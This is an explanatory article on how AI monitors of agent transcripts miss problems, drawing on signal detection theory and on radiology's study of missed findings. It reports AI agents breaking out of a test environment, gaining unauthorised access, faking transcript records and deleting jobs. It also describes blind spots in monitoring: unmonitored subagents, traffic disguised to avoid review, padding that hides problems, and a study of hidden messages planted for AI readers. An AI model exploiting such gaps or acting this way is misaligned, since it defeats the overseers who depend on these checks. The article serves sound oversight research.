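# Missed detections in AI monitors: how to measure and reduce failures that leave no report

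## What is a missed detection, and why is it hard to study?

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads the work of another AI system and decides whether to report a problem in it. Companies that build large AI models now run monitors on their own AI agents. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out long tasks, such as writing code or running experiments, with little human help. Each task leaves a transcript, which records the agent's instructions, writing and actions. Agents produce far more transcripts than people could read, so the monitor reads them instead and flags anything that looks wrong, such as an agent deleting files that nobody asked it to delete.

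A missed detection, or miss, is a problem that the monitor does not flag. Medical researchers call this a false negative. Misses matter because they produce no report, and people tend to take the absence of a report as a sign that nothing went wrong.

### From transcript to human reviewer

Most monitoring of this kind happens offline, meaning the monitor reads a transcript after the agent has acted. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the basic sequence. A monitor reviews transcripts and flags suspicious activity, then human reviewers examine what it flagged, judge whether it is concerning and decide what to do.

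Working systems have more stages than that. Anthropic described its own system in an April 2026 risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model. One monitor reads only what the agent produces, including its written reasoning. A second monitor also reads the agent's inputs, but only for a sample of the traffic and everything the first monitor flagged. Filters then remove common kinds of false alarm, discarding 95% of the second monitor's flags. A summarising tool condenses the rest, and researchers read around 50 transcripts a week.

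According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic flags one to two of every thousand transcripts, or roughly 100,000 a week, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. About 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000, reach human review.

### Four outcomes and four rates

A transcript either contains a real problem or does not, and the monitor either flags the transcript or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

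| | Monitor flags it | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Real problem** | Hit | Miss |
| **Acceptable** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Four rates come out of the table:

- Detection rate = hits ÷ (hits + misses). This is the share of real problems that the monitor flags, also known as recall or, in medicine, sensitivity.
- Specificity = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + false alarms). This is the share of acceptable transcripts that the monitor rightly leaves alone.
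- Precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms), the share of flags that point to a real problem.
- Prevalence = (hits + misses) ÷ all transcripts, which describes the traffic and not the monitor.

The detection rate, or recall, uses only the top row of the table, so an experimenter needs known problems to measure it. Specificity uses only the bottom row, so measuring it requires known clean cases. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), which tests eight AI monitors on the step-by-step reasoning of other models, reports only recall for two groups made up entirely of faulty reasoning. It reports specificity only for the full dataset, which also contains clean examples. Precision uses only the left-hand column, which a company can observe completely because every case in it was flagged.

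Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 transcripts and raises 1,100 flags. Reviewers check every flag and find that 100 are real, so precision is about 9%. The reviewers still don't know how many problems the full million transcripts contain, because their results fit very different totals equally well.

| | If 110 problems existed | If 10,000 problems existed |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
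| Misses | 10 | 9,900 |
| Correct silences | 998,890 | 989,000 |
| Precision | 9% | 9% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Detection rate | 91% | 1% |
| Prevalence | 0.011% | 1% |

The monitor is very good if there are 110 problems and close to useless if there are 10,000, but reviewers would see the same 1,100 flags and reach the same verdicts in both cases. Specificity would also be nearly the same, because there are so many acceptable transcripts that adding or removing 9,890 hardly changes it.

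From the flags, we can calculate only the product of the detection rate and the prevalence of problems. This equals hits divided by all transcripts, here 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. A high detection rate with few problems gives the same result as a low detection rate with many. Reviewing the flags more carefully cannot distinguish these cases, because that requires some knowledge of the 998,900 transcripts the monitor did not flag. Trends are ambiguous for the same reason. If hits halve from one month to the next, the agents may be behaving better or the monitor may be catching less.

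### Why checking the flags does not reveal the misses

Medical researchers have long known this problem as verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains the usual example, prostate cancer testing. The PSA test measures a protein in the blood, and a biopsy shows whether a man has cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only when the PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they learn little about whether men below the threshold have cancer.

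*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only positive results get the definitive check, researchers overestimate the detection rate and underestimate specificity. The monitor above is an extreme case. Anyone who counted only the 1,100 checked transcripts would find 100 real problems and 1,000 acceptable transcripts, all of them flagged, and would compute a detection rate of 100% and a specificity of zero. Both figures result from which transcripts were checked and don't measure the monitor's quality.

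In practice, researchers usually check some negative results, but they check a smaller share of negatives than of positives. In a study of lung scans for blood clots that the radiology paper describes, only 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans went on to the reference test. Researchers often overlook how this affects their results. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 investigations, and another by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein that found the bias in 54% of 112 studies. Statistical corrections exist, but they need at least some checked negatives.

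A company's investigation of its own monitoring failure can also miss misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges between contractors and its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, screen every human message from the period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the exercise transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the flagged transcripts, but any misuse that Sonnet 5 overlooked would be among the unflagged ones, which staff did not read in the review as described.

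A false alarm leaves a flag, the passage that triggered it and often a written reason. A reviewer whose time it wasted also has a motive to complain. Engineers can collect such cases, find what they have in common and adjust the monitor. A miss, however, leaves no report to inspect. The transcript may still be in storage, but nothing distinguishes it from the acceptable ones around it.

This probably biases maintenance toward fewer alerts. In its April update, Anthropic acknowledges that it regularly changes its second-stage filters without evaluating the effect on recall. A change that removes false alarms shortens the reviewers' queue within days. If it also removes alerts about real problems, the queue gets even shorter, and nobody sees a reason to object.

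Events outside the monitor sometimes reveal misses. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. According to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Misses found this way are a poor sample of misses in general, because they are more likely to have done visible damage or to resemble something already in the news.

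### Four places where a report can be lost

"The monitor missed it" can describe several failures. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides the assessment of monitoring into coverage, accuracy, and escalation and review. It helps to split accuracy into noticing a problem and reporting it, because these can fail separately. A report can therefore be lost at any of four stages: coverage, noticing, reporting, or escalation and review.

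**The monitor never received the case.** Sampling alone can cause this. Anthropic's April update reports a sampling rate of 25% for steps in which an agent takes an action in the most common agent software, and 0.2% for other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If steps are sampled independently, a task with ten such steps has a 94% chance of having at least one sampled at the higher rate and a 2% chance at the lower rate. Even if a step is sampled, it may come before the harmful one.

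Other gaps are accidental. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring from the inside. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found a single setting that could make agent traffic look like something else, which would probably let it escape monitoring. METR also found that the system missed all calls to subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). In July 2026, internal OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had estimated that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored, but its monitors of agents' reasoning did not run on the tests involved. A monitor can also receive a false record. In the same incident, agents learned to fake the commands and outputs in their transcripts, and this affected roughly 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators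 reviewed.

A blog commentary on Anthropic's next risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights a particularly clear case. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started subagents, which were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, and people found out because the jobs were gone.

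**The monitor received the case but did not detect the problem.** Anthropic ran one of its monitors on 20 difficult test cases, and it flagged 87% of them. When Anthropic added 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless text before each case and another 200,000 after it, the figure fell to 32%. The problem had not changed, so the added text most likely caused the monitor to miss it. Anthropic considers the test with added text less like its real set-up, where the monitor runs many times over a single transcript.

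**The monitor noticed the problem but did not flag it.** The clearest evidence that a model can notice a problem without reporting it comes from AI assistants, not monitors. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) gave four models routine tasks, such as checking a reservation, and planted messages to another AI in the material the models had to read. Some messages asked for something harmful, such as cancelling the booking and hiding the change. When these were in plain text and the models had no instruction to report such things, the models told the user that another AI was being addressed in 16 of 128 sessions. With one added sentence asking for reports, they did so in 127 of 128.

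Failure to read the text is very unlikely to explain that gap, because the models recovered a code inside the plain-text messages in 511 of 512 sessions. But a model can copy out a code without understanding the message around it, and the added sentence may also have made the models look more carefully. Guey and colleagues therefore checked individual sessions and found eleven in which a model had interpreted a plain-text message and still did not tell its user. They caution that silence alone does not prove intent.

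A monitor's reporting format can produce the same result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge, meaning a language model that scores another system's work, in a service where AI agents handle customer transactions. The judge scored conversations under three headings. Of 30 confirmed kinds of defect, 15 fell under none of them, so the judge had nowhere to record them in its scores. Its free-text notes, unlike its official verdict, can show whether it detected a defect anyway. Anthropic has read some of its monitors' reasoning and believes that they report what they notice, so this kind of loss seems less likely in its system, though it does not say how much of the reasoning it read.

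**A later step dropped the flag.** Anthropic's April update describes two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither was ultimately reported. Anthropic thinks the second stage was probably too focused on high-risk scenarios to pass them on. The damage resembles that in the August case, in which the monitor flagged nothing.

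Anthropic has tested this stage only lightly. It inserted five transcripts from an attack exercise into a day's traffic, and four of them surfaced. With so few cases, that result is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct flags on faulty training tasks as false positives, which kept those tasks in use too long.

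Losses at the four places compound. If each one passes on 90% of the problem cases it receives, only 66% reach a person who acts on them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A published flag rate for test attacks is therefore an upper limit on the share that reach such a person. GovAI criticises Anthropic for reporting how often monitors flag test attacks but not how often those attacks reach human review.

To know how far to trust a monitor that reports nothing, we need to count its misses and find out what kind they are. Counting them requires evidence about unflagged cases that doesn't depend on the monitor's own flags. Sorting them matters because different kinds of misses need very different fixes. For example, wider coverage won't help a monitor that fails to flag problems in what it already reviews, and a more accurate monitor won't help if a filter deletes its flags. Sorting also requires records,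 which may not exist. Anthropic believes that the unmonitored agent on its cluster meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

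## Did the monitor fail to tell good from bad, or set its threshold too high?

A monitor can miss a real problem in a transcript for two broad reasons. It may be unable to distinguish the problem from acceptable work, in which case it needs a better model or better information. Or it may have scored the transcript as somewhat suspicious but below the threshold for reporting, in which case lowering the threshold may be enough.

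Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. David Green and John Swets set it out in their 1966 book *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, but Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, traces the idea behind it to Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century founder of experimental psychology. Fechner treated sensations as noisy measurements. Someone who compares a 20-gram weight with an 18-gram weight will occasionally judge the lighter one heavier. On Fechner's account, the lighter weight really did feel heavier that time, so the person wasn't guessing.

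### Two overlapping curves and a threshold

Suppose a monitor gives every transcript a suspicion score, even if no one sees the score. Scores for acceptable transcripts scatter around a low average, and scores for transcripts with real problems scatter around a higher one. The simplest form of the theory assumes that both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. The curves overlap, so some acceptable transcripts score higher than some with real problems. The monitor flags everything above a threshold, called the criterion. Raising the criterion produces more misses and fewer false alarms, and lowering it does the opposite.

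Two numbers describe such a monitor. Let H be the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of acceptable cases that the monitor flags (one minus specificity). Then:

- Discriminability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the monitor cannot distinguish problems from acceptable work, and at d′ = 4 the curves hardly overlap. The criterion, c, is the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves. The monitor flags sparingly when c is positive and readily when c is negative.

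Two hypothetical monitors both miss 30% of problems. Monitor A raises false alarms on 1% of acceptable transcripts and Monitor B on 20%. For Monitor A, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.01) is −2.33, which gives a d′ of 2.85.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 20% |
| d′ | 2.85 | 1.37 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Detection rate with the threshold moved to give 5% false alarms | 89% | 39% |

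The last row comes from rearranging the formula for d′ into H = Φ[d′ + z(F)], where Φ is the inverse of z. Plotting H against F for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. When d′ is zero, the curve is a straight diagonal. Higher values bend it towards the top left corner, where detection is perfect and there are no false alarms. Changing the threshold moves a monitor along its curve, and only a change in discriminability moves it to a different curve.

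Monitor A misses problems mainly because its threshold is high. Its owner could cut misses from 30% to 11% by accepting five times as many false alarms. Monitor B has no good threshold. It would have to flag 44% of acceptable transcripts to catch 89% of problems, as Monitor A could, so its owner should look for a better model or give this one more information.

### The best threshold depends on prevalence and costs

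Even a monitor that makes the best possible use of its evidence may miss most problems. To see why, suppose it observes a score x. It should flag the transcript if silence would cost more on average than a flag:

P(problem given x) × cost of a miss > P(acceptable given x) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, this is the same as flagging whenever x is more than β times as likely to come from a problem as from acceptable work, where p is the prevalence and

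β = [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

If the two bell curves have equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint between them is e^(d′x), so the best criterion is c = ln(β) ÷ d′.

Suppose a monitor has a d′ of 2, misses and false alarms are equally bad, and 1% of transcripts contain a problem. Then β is 99 and the best criterion, c, is ln(99) ÷ 2, or about 2.30. The detection rate is Φ(d′/2 − c) = Φ(−1.30), or about 10%, so even with the best criterion the monitor misses about 90% of problems. In a million transcripts, 10,000 of them with problems, it would catch about 970 and raise about 480 false alarms. That is about 9,500 errors in total, compared with 10,000 for a monitor that never flags anything.

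A developer who tunes such a monitor for the fewest total errors on realistic traffic will therefore make it flag almost nothing. (People also miss more problems when problems are rare, for reasons covered in a later section.) Weighting misses more heavily or improving discriminability can change this result. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the weighting exactly cancels the low prevalence, so the best criterion is zero and the monitor catches 84% of problems. But it also flags about 157,000 acceptable transcripts, and only 5% of its flags are real problems. If the two errors count equally but d′ is 4, the ideal observer misses only 20% of problems.

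Language models do not adjust their thresholds in this ideal way when someone tells them the prevalence. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds by ln(16), or 2.77, between the two statements. Six base models, which had not yet gone through the training that turns a model into an assistant, shifted by only 6% to 51% of that amount. After this further training, five of the six shifted too much, by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount, and the wording of the sentence changed the size of the shift. Judging authorship is not monitoring, but a company that writes an estimated prevalence into its monitor's instructions should probably measure what the sentence does. (Methods for setting a threshold with a statistical guarantee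 belong with the remedies, later on.)

### What instructions change

The easiest way to adjust a language model used as a monitor is to rewrite its instructions. The best evidence on how new instructions change a model's behavior comes from a related task, refusing unsafe requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under many system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm.

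Clearer prompts made the models readier to refuse. The average criterion (c) fell from 0.51 with vague instructions to 0.44 with explicit ones, and to 0.36 when the prompt also told the model what to do if unsure. Average discriminability (d′) stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. For a typical model with a d′ of 2.4, the full shift in c would cut misses from about 24% to 20% and raise false alarms from about 4.4% to 5.9%. The type of prompt affected d′ much less, and less consistently, than it affected c. The choice of model affected d′ far more than the prompt did.

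If monitors behave similarly, telling them to "report anything suspicious" will produce more correct flags and more false alarms, but won't help them recognise a subtle problem. This is likely but not certain. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested their three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each, and an earlier study found something different. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how well three small models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones on trivia questions. A prompt asking for caution hardly moved the criterion and slightly lowered discriminability. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, moved both measures rather than the criterion alone, because it changed the answers as well as the confidence attached to them.

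Research on when AI agents should act also suggests that discriminability and threshold are separate properties. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 models on 1,880 questions about whether to use a tool on a physical object, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one, with the right answers set by a fixed rule. Discriminability generally rose with size within a model family. The threshold for acting did not depend on size in any simple way, and of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned towards acting and the other against it. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, finds that the clearest difference between developers is in their models' thresholds for action.

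Dong and colleagues also altered four models' internal activations to make the models more likely to act, then trained each model to imitate its altered copy. This shifted the criterion but did not significantly change discriminability. Training on the right answers, by contrast, raised discriminability and improved accuracy by 17 to 24 points, but the gain did not carry over to other tests.

A model's criterion on these questions did not predict its criterion on When2Call, a test of when to use software tools (the correlation was −0.01). A monitor calibrated on a single test set may therefore have the wrong threshold for other tasks. For example, a threshold that works for catching deleted files may be far too strict for catching falsified results.

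A third explanation for a miss is that the model has the information it needs to tell good from bad but fails to use it properly in its answers. In Laubrock's study, one model's d′ on newspaper articles was −1.01 after assistant training, so it rated human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. Changing the threshold can't correct a reversed ordering. Yet simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations separated the same articles well, with a median d′ of 2.66. Including sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved most of the models tested on short chat messages. It may therefore be worth trying labelled examples before replacing a monitor that has low discriminability.

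### Does a convincing account of the work hide its errors?

Monitors often read an agent's description of what it did and checked, and a confident description might make them miss more errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 19 tasks built from restaurant reviews. An AI assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's requirements or broke exactly one. A second model, the overseer, then accepted or rejected the recommendation.

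Chen and colleagues kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied only the assistant's account of its checking. At one extreme there was no account. At the other, a detailed account falsely claimed that the assistant had re-examined the very requirement that its choice broke. Five overseers made 4,551 usable judgments, about half of them on flawed recommendations. These are the pooled results for the half of the experiment in which the reviews did not show which restaurant they described:

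| Account of checking | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Concise | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with the false claim | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer accounts lowered accuracy only because they made the overseers reject more correct work. They did not hide the errors. Across the whole experiment, 98% of the correct rejections named the requirement that the recommendation broke, so the overseers were not just rejecting everything. The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3-next-80b wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no account and 96% with the false claim, while two Claude Opus models changed much less.

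The wrong rejections came partly from a fault in the display. In about 60% of them, the stated reason was that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review was about. When Chen and colleagues labelled the reviews, that reason no longer appeared and false alarms fell sharply. Three of the five overseers still rejected more correct work as the accounts grew longer.

The data clearly show a greater readiness to reject, but they cannot show that discriminability stayed constant, because d′ depends on the number of cases when the detection rate is 100%. At that rate, z is infinite, so researchers adjust the counts. The usual method adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of problem cases. Each row is based on about 285 flawed recommendations, so a perfect record becomes 285.5 ÷ 286, or 99.8%, and d′ comes out near 2.7. With ten times as many cases and the same perfect record,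 d′ would have been about 3.3.

A larger limit is that the review exposing the error was always in view, among a handful of short excerpts. Chen and colleagues say that their results leave open whether an account can mask a concealed error. Their overseers also didn't have the problem that matters most here, since all the pooled criteria are negative and misses were very rare. If a monitor had to search hundreds of pages for one bad command, a claim that everything was checked might discourage it from looking more closely, and this experiment could not have detected that effect.

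### What single-number scores hide

A detection rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. When Anthropic surrounded difficult test cases with harmless text, its monitor flagged far fewer of them. The extra text may have made the problems harder to distinguish, or it may have lowered every suspicion score so that fewer cases crossed the threshold. Determining which happened would require the false-alarm rate with and without the added text.

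Percent correct counts false alarms, but it combines a monitor's ability to tell good from bad with where it sets its threshold. Wixted gives the example of two people trying to recognise faces. One correctly identifies 84% of the faces seen before and 84% of the new ones, while the other identifies 98% of the old faces but only 50% of the new ones. Their average scores are 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. The second person is more willing to call a face familiar. Conversely, Dong and colleagues found two models with nearly equal balanced accuracy on When2Call, 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely used the tool and the other used it most of the time. *FearCaut-Qwen*, a 2026 paper on a model that rates damaged buildings, points out that ordinary classification scores cannot show whether training has taught a model to recognise unsafe buildings or made it more willing to call every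 building unsafe.

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI use a different score in *Monitoring Monitorability* to compare how well different models can be monitored. They multiply the detection rate by specificity and call the result g-mean². A monitor that flags at random half the time scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero. Models differ in how often they misbehave, so the researchers had good reason to choose a score that doesn't change with prevalence, as common alternatives such as accuracy and F1 (which combines precision and detection rate) do.

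But the score still doesn't show where the threshold is set. A monitor with 70% detection and 99% specificity scores 0.69, and so does one with 99% detection and 70% specificity. Both have a d′ of 2.85, but one misses 30% of problems and the other 1%. Moving Monitor A's threshold to the midpoint would raise its score from 0.69 to 0.85 without making it any better at recognising problems. The score also barely changes with differences in the false alarm rate that matter at the scale of real traffic. Raising specificity from 99% to 99.9% lifts Monitor A's score by less than 0.01 but removes 9,000 false alarms from every million acceptable transcripts.

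Guan and colleagues also report the rates of misses and false alarms separately. These rates show that several of the low scores on tests of misbehaviour came mostly from false alarms, not misses. The researchers did not set their monitors to a fixed false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, where they expect false alarms to be less frequent than in their tests.

Researchers also report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen problem gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable case. It would be 0.98 for Monitor A and 0.83 for Monitor B. AUROC summarises all possible thresholds, so it cannot show how a monitor performs at the one in use. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) compared two language models used as monitors with a rule-based detector. The models had a higher AUROC, 0.96 against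 0.90, but at the thresholds applied, only 72% and 74% of their flags were correct, against 98% for the rule.

### Where the method breaks down

The calculations so far assume that both curves have the same width. Cacioli tested this by plotting z(H) against z(F) across thresholds, which should give a line with a slope of 1 if the widths are equal. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, mostly between 0.5 and 0.85. Correct answers played the role of the signal in this test, so their scores spread more widely than those of wrong answers. Real problems in transcripts probably vary widely too, since some are blatant and others barely visible.

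This affects the earlier comparison. With a slope of 0.6, moving to 5% false alarms would give Monitor A a detection rate of 82% instead of 89%, and Monitor B 52% instead of 39%. Monitor A is still clearly better, but the gap shrinks from 50 points to about 31. Monitor A's d′ would also appear to drop from 2.85 to 2.58, although only its threshold had moved. Researchers can use a corrected measure instead:

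dₐ = √[2 ÷ (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the slope, the width of the acceptable curve divided by the width of the problem curve. Estimating s requires results at several thresholds, so yes-or-no verdicts at a single setting are not enough.

A usable monitor must have a very low false-alarm rate, which also makes d′ hard to estimate. Suppose a monitor raises no false alarms on 100 acceptable cases. The standard adjustment, which Gupta and Tanwisuth take from Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), changes its false-alarm rate from zero to 0.5%. If it raises none on 10,000 cases, the adjusted rate is 0.005%, and d′ is 1.3 higher, even though the monitor raised no false alarms in either test. Estimates from small sets of acceptable cases are therefore a poor guide to how a monitor will perform on millions of transcripts.

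Discriminability also depends on the problems in the test. A monitor may have a d′ of 4 for deleted files and 1 for subtly biased research, so the value from a test that includes both will depend on the proportion of each. When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated their analysis on matched subsets of requests, the absolute values changed, but the main effects on the criterion kept the same direction. Comparisons between monitors are most reliable when the monitors are tested on identical cases.

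Both measures need accurate ground-truth labels, because errors in the labels distort the results. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting a judge's false-accept and false-reject rates against trusted labels. In Cacioli's study, a manual check showed that the automatic scoring had marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong, which lowered the estimates of discriminability. Guan and colleagues found that their monitors often flagged agents that had attempted sabotage and failed. The labels treated those cases as acceptable, so sensible flags counted as false alarms until the researchers filtered some of them out.

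A company that has checked only its flags cannot calculate d′ or c. In the earlier example, the same flags were consistent with either 110 or 10,000 problems. The monitor's d′ would be about 4.4, which is excellent, if there were 110 problems, but only about 0.8 if there were 10,000. At 0.8, no threshold would make it a good monitor.

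## What have radiologists learned from studying missed findings?

Like the owners of AI monitors, radiologists get no warning when they wrongly report a scan as normal, but they can often find out later. Hospitals keep the images, and an overlooked tumour tends to grow until it causes symptoms or appears on another scan. Brady (2016) notes in *Error and discrepancy in radiology* that other doctors can rarely revisit their decisions in this way and have published less about their errors.

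### Radiologists disagree with each other and with themselves

The radiologist L. Henry Garland began studying reader error in the late 1940s. Until then, most doctors blamed disagreements about images on ignorance, negligence or poor pictures, according to the 2026 review *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*. *Let us talk about mistakes* summarises Garland's 1959 study of 5,000 chest X-rays, which found that readers disagreed with each other 30% of the time and with their own earlier readings 21% of the time.

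The problem persists with newer scans. In a 2010 study that Brady describes, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal scans without seeing the original reports. They had major disagreements with 26% of their colleagues' reports and 32% of their own. Signal detection theory predicts this kind of inconsistency in borderline cases.

Disagreement alone doesn't show who was right, so researchers need a reference standard to measure a miss rate. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports that Garland's readers, measured against a panel of experts, were wrong on 33% of films that contained an abnormality, and it puts the error rate in ordinary practice at about 4%. Much of the difference may arise because the 4% is a share of all films, many of which are normal. If radiologists miss a third of abnormalities and 12% of films contain one, misses make up 4% of all readings.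 Likewise, a monitor that is wrong on 4% of transcripts could be missing a third of all problems, or all of them if only 4% of transcripts contain one.

### Looking back from a later diagnosis

In a look-back review, radiologists re-examine the earlier images of patients who turned out to have a disease. Brady lists several such studies. Forrest and colleagues (1981) found that 40% of the lung cancers they reviewed had been visible on earlier chest X-rays but not reported. Muhm and colleagues (1983) found that 90% of the lung cancers detected in a screening programme were visible in retrospect on earlier X-rays, in one case 53 months earlier.

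People who know how something turned out tend to believe that they would have predicted it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Harvey and colleagues (1993) measured how much this affects look-back reviews, using earlier mammograms (breast X-rays) from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers who didn't know about the cancer found evidence of it in 41% of cases, and reviewers who did know found it in 75%.

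The 75% figure is roughly the share of cancers that had left some visible trace, while the 41% figure is closer to the share that another radiologist might have caught. Even 41% may be too high for everyday work, since reviewers in a study probably expect more cancers than usual and look harder. It is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because reviewers who flag 41% of these mammograms might flag many healthy women's mammograms too.

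Researchers have found several ways to limit the bias. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025) mixed 90 normal mammograms in with the cancer cases so that reviewers couldn't assume there was something to find. A Norwegian trial, described in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, used two rounds of review. Five radiologists first scored 110 earlier examinations without knowing the outcome. None of the five saw anything suspicious in 53 of them, and the team classified those cancers as invisible at the time. The radiologists then discussed only the other 57, this time knowing where the cancer was.

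### Cancers that appear between screenings

Breast screening programmes track possible misses by counting interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening mammogram and before the next one is due. Houssami and Hunter (2017) write in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* that most programmes that screen every two years report 8 to 21 interval cancers per 10,000 screenings.

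An interval cancer may have been too small to see at screening, or may not have existed yet, so reviewers compare the screening mammogram with the one taken at diagnosis to judge whether it was missed. They usually sort the cases into true interval cancers (not visible at screening), minimal signs (faint signs a careful reader could reasonably have passed over), missed cancers, and occult cancers (not visible on a mammogram even at diagnosis). Houssami and Hunter estimate that 20–25% of interval cancers were missed.

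That share depends heavily on how reviewers work. Earlier reviews found shares from 4% to 40%, according to *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In that study, three radiologists who knew the outcomes classified 8 of 46 interval cancers (17%) as missed and 19 (41%) as not visible. The remaining 19 had minimal signs, and a stricter or more lenient panel could have moved many of those into another group.

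A problem that surfaces soon after an all-clear is more likely to have been visible at the time, so timing can help identify misses with less reliance on anyone's judgement. In a Dutch study of 800 interval cancers that Houssami and Hunter cite, reviewers classified 31% of those from the first year after screening as missed, compared with 19% of those from the second.

Moshina and colleagues also ran an AI model on the 46 screening examinations. It gave 27 of them an intermediate or high risk score, but its highest-scoring mark was in the right place in only 16 of those. In the other 11, a radiologist who checked the marked spot might well have dismissed it, so counting all 27 as caught cancers could overstate how many the model would have detected. Counting a monitor's flags as hits without checking which passage it flagged could lead to the same error.

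### Search, recognition and decision

Look-back reviews show that a radiologist missed something visible but not how. In 1978 Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and Dennis Carmody recorded radiologists' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, which are small round spots that may be cancer. The researchers knew where the nodules were, so they could check whether a radiologist who missed one had looked at it. They divided misses into three kinds, using a rule that *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* sets out:

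| Kind of miss | Eye movements | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Gaze never came within 2.8 degrees of the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition | Gaze rested there for less than 600 milliseconds | 25% |
| Decision | Gaze rested there for longer, but the radiologist did not report the nodule | 45% |

In 70% of misses, then, the radiologist had looked at the nodule, so telling radiologists to search more of the image would do little to prevent those misses.

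It is harder to tell whether a miss was a failure of recognition or of decision than to tell whether the radiologist looked at the abnormality. Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, note that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single time limit will misclassify some misses. One team instead had radiologists describe their search aloud. This method attributed fewer misses to decisions, but radiologists also missed less, so describing the search aloud had changed the behaviour it was meant to record.

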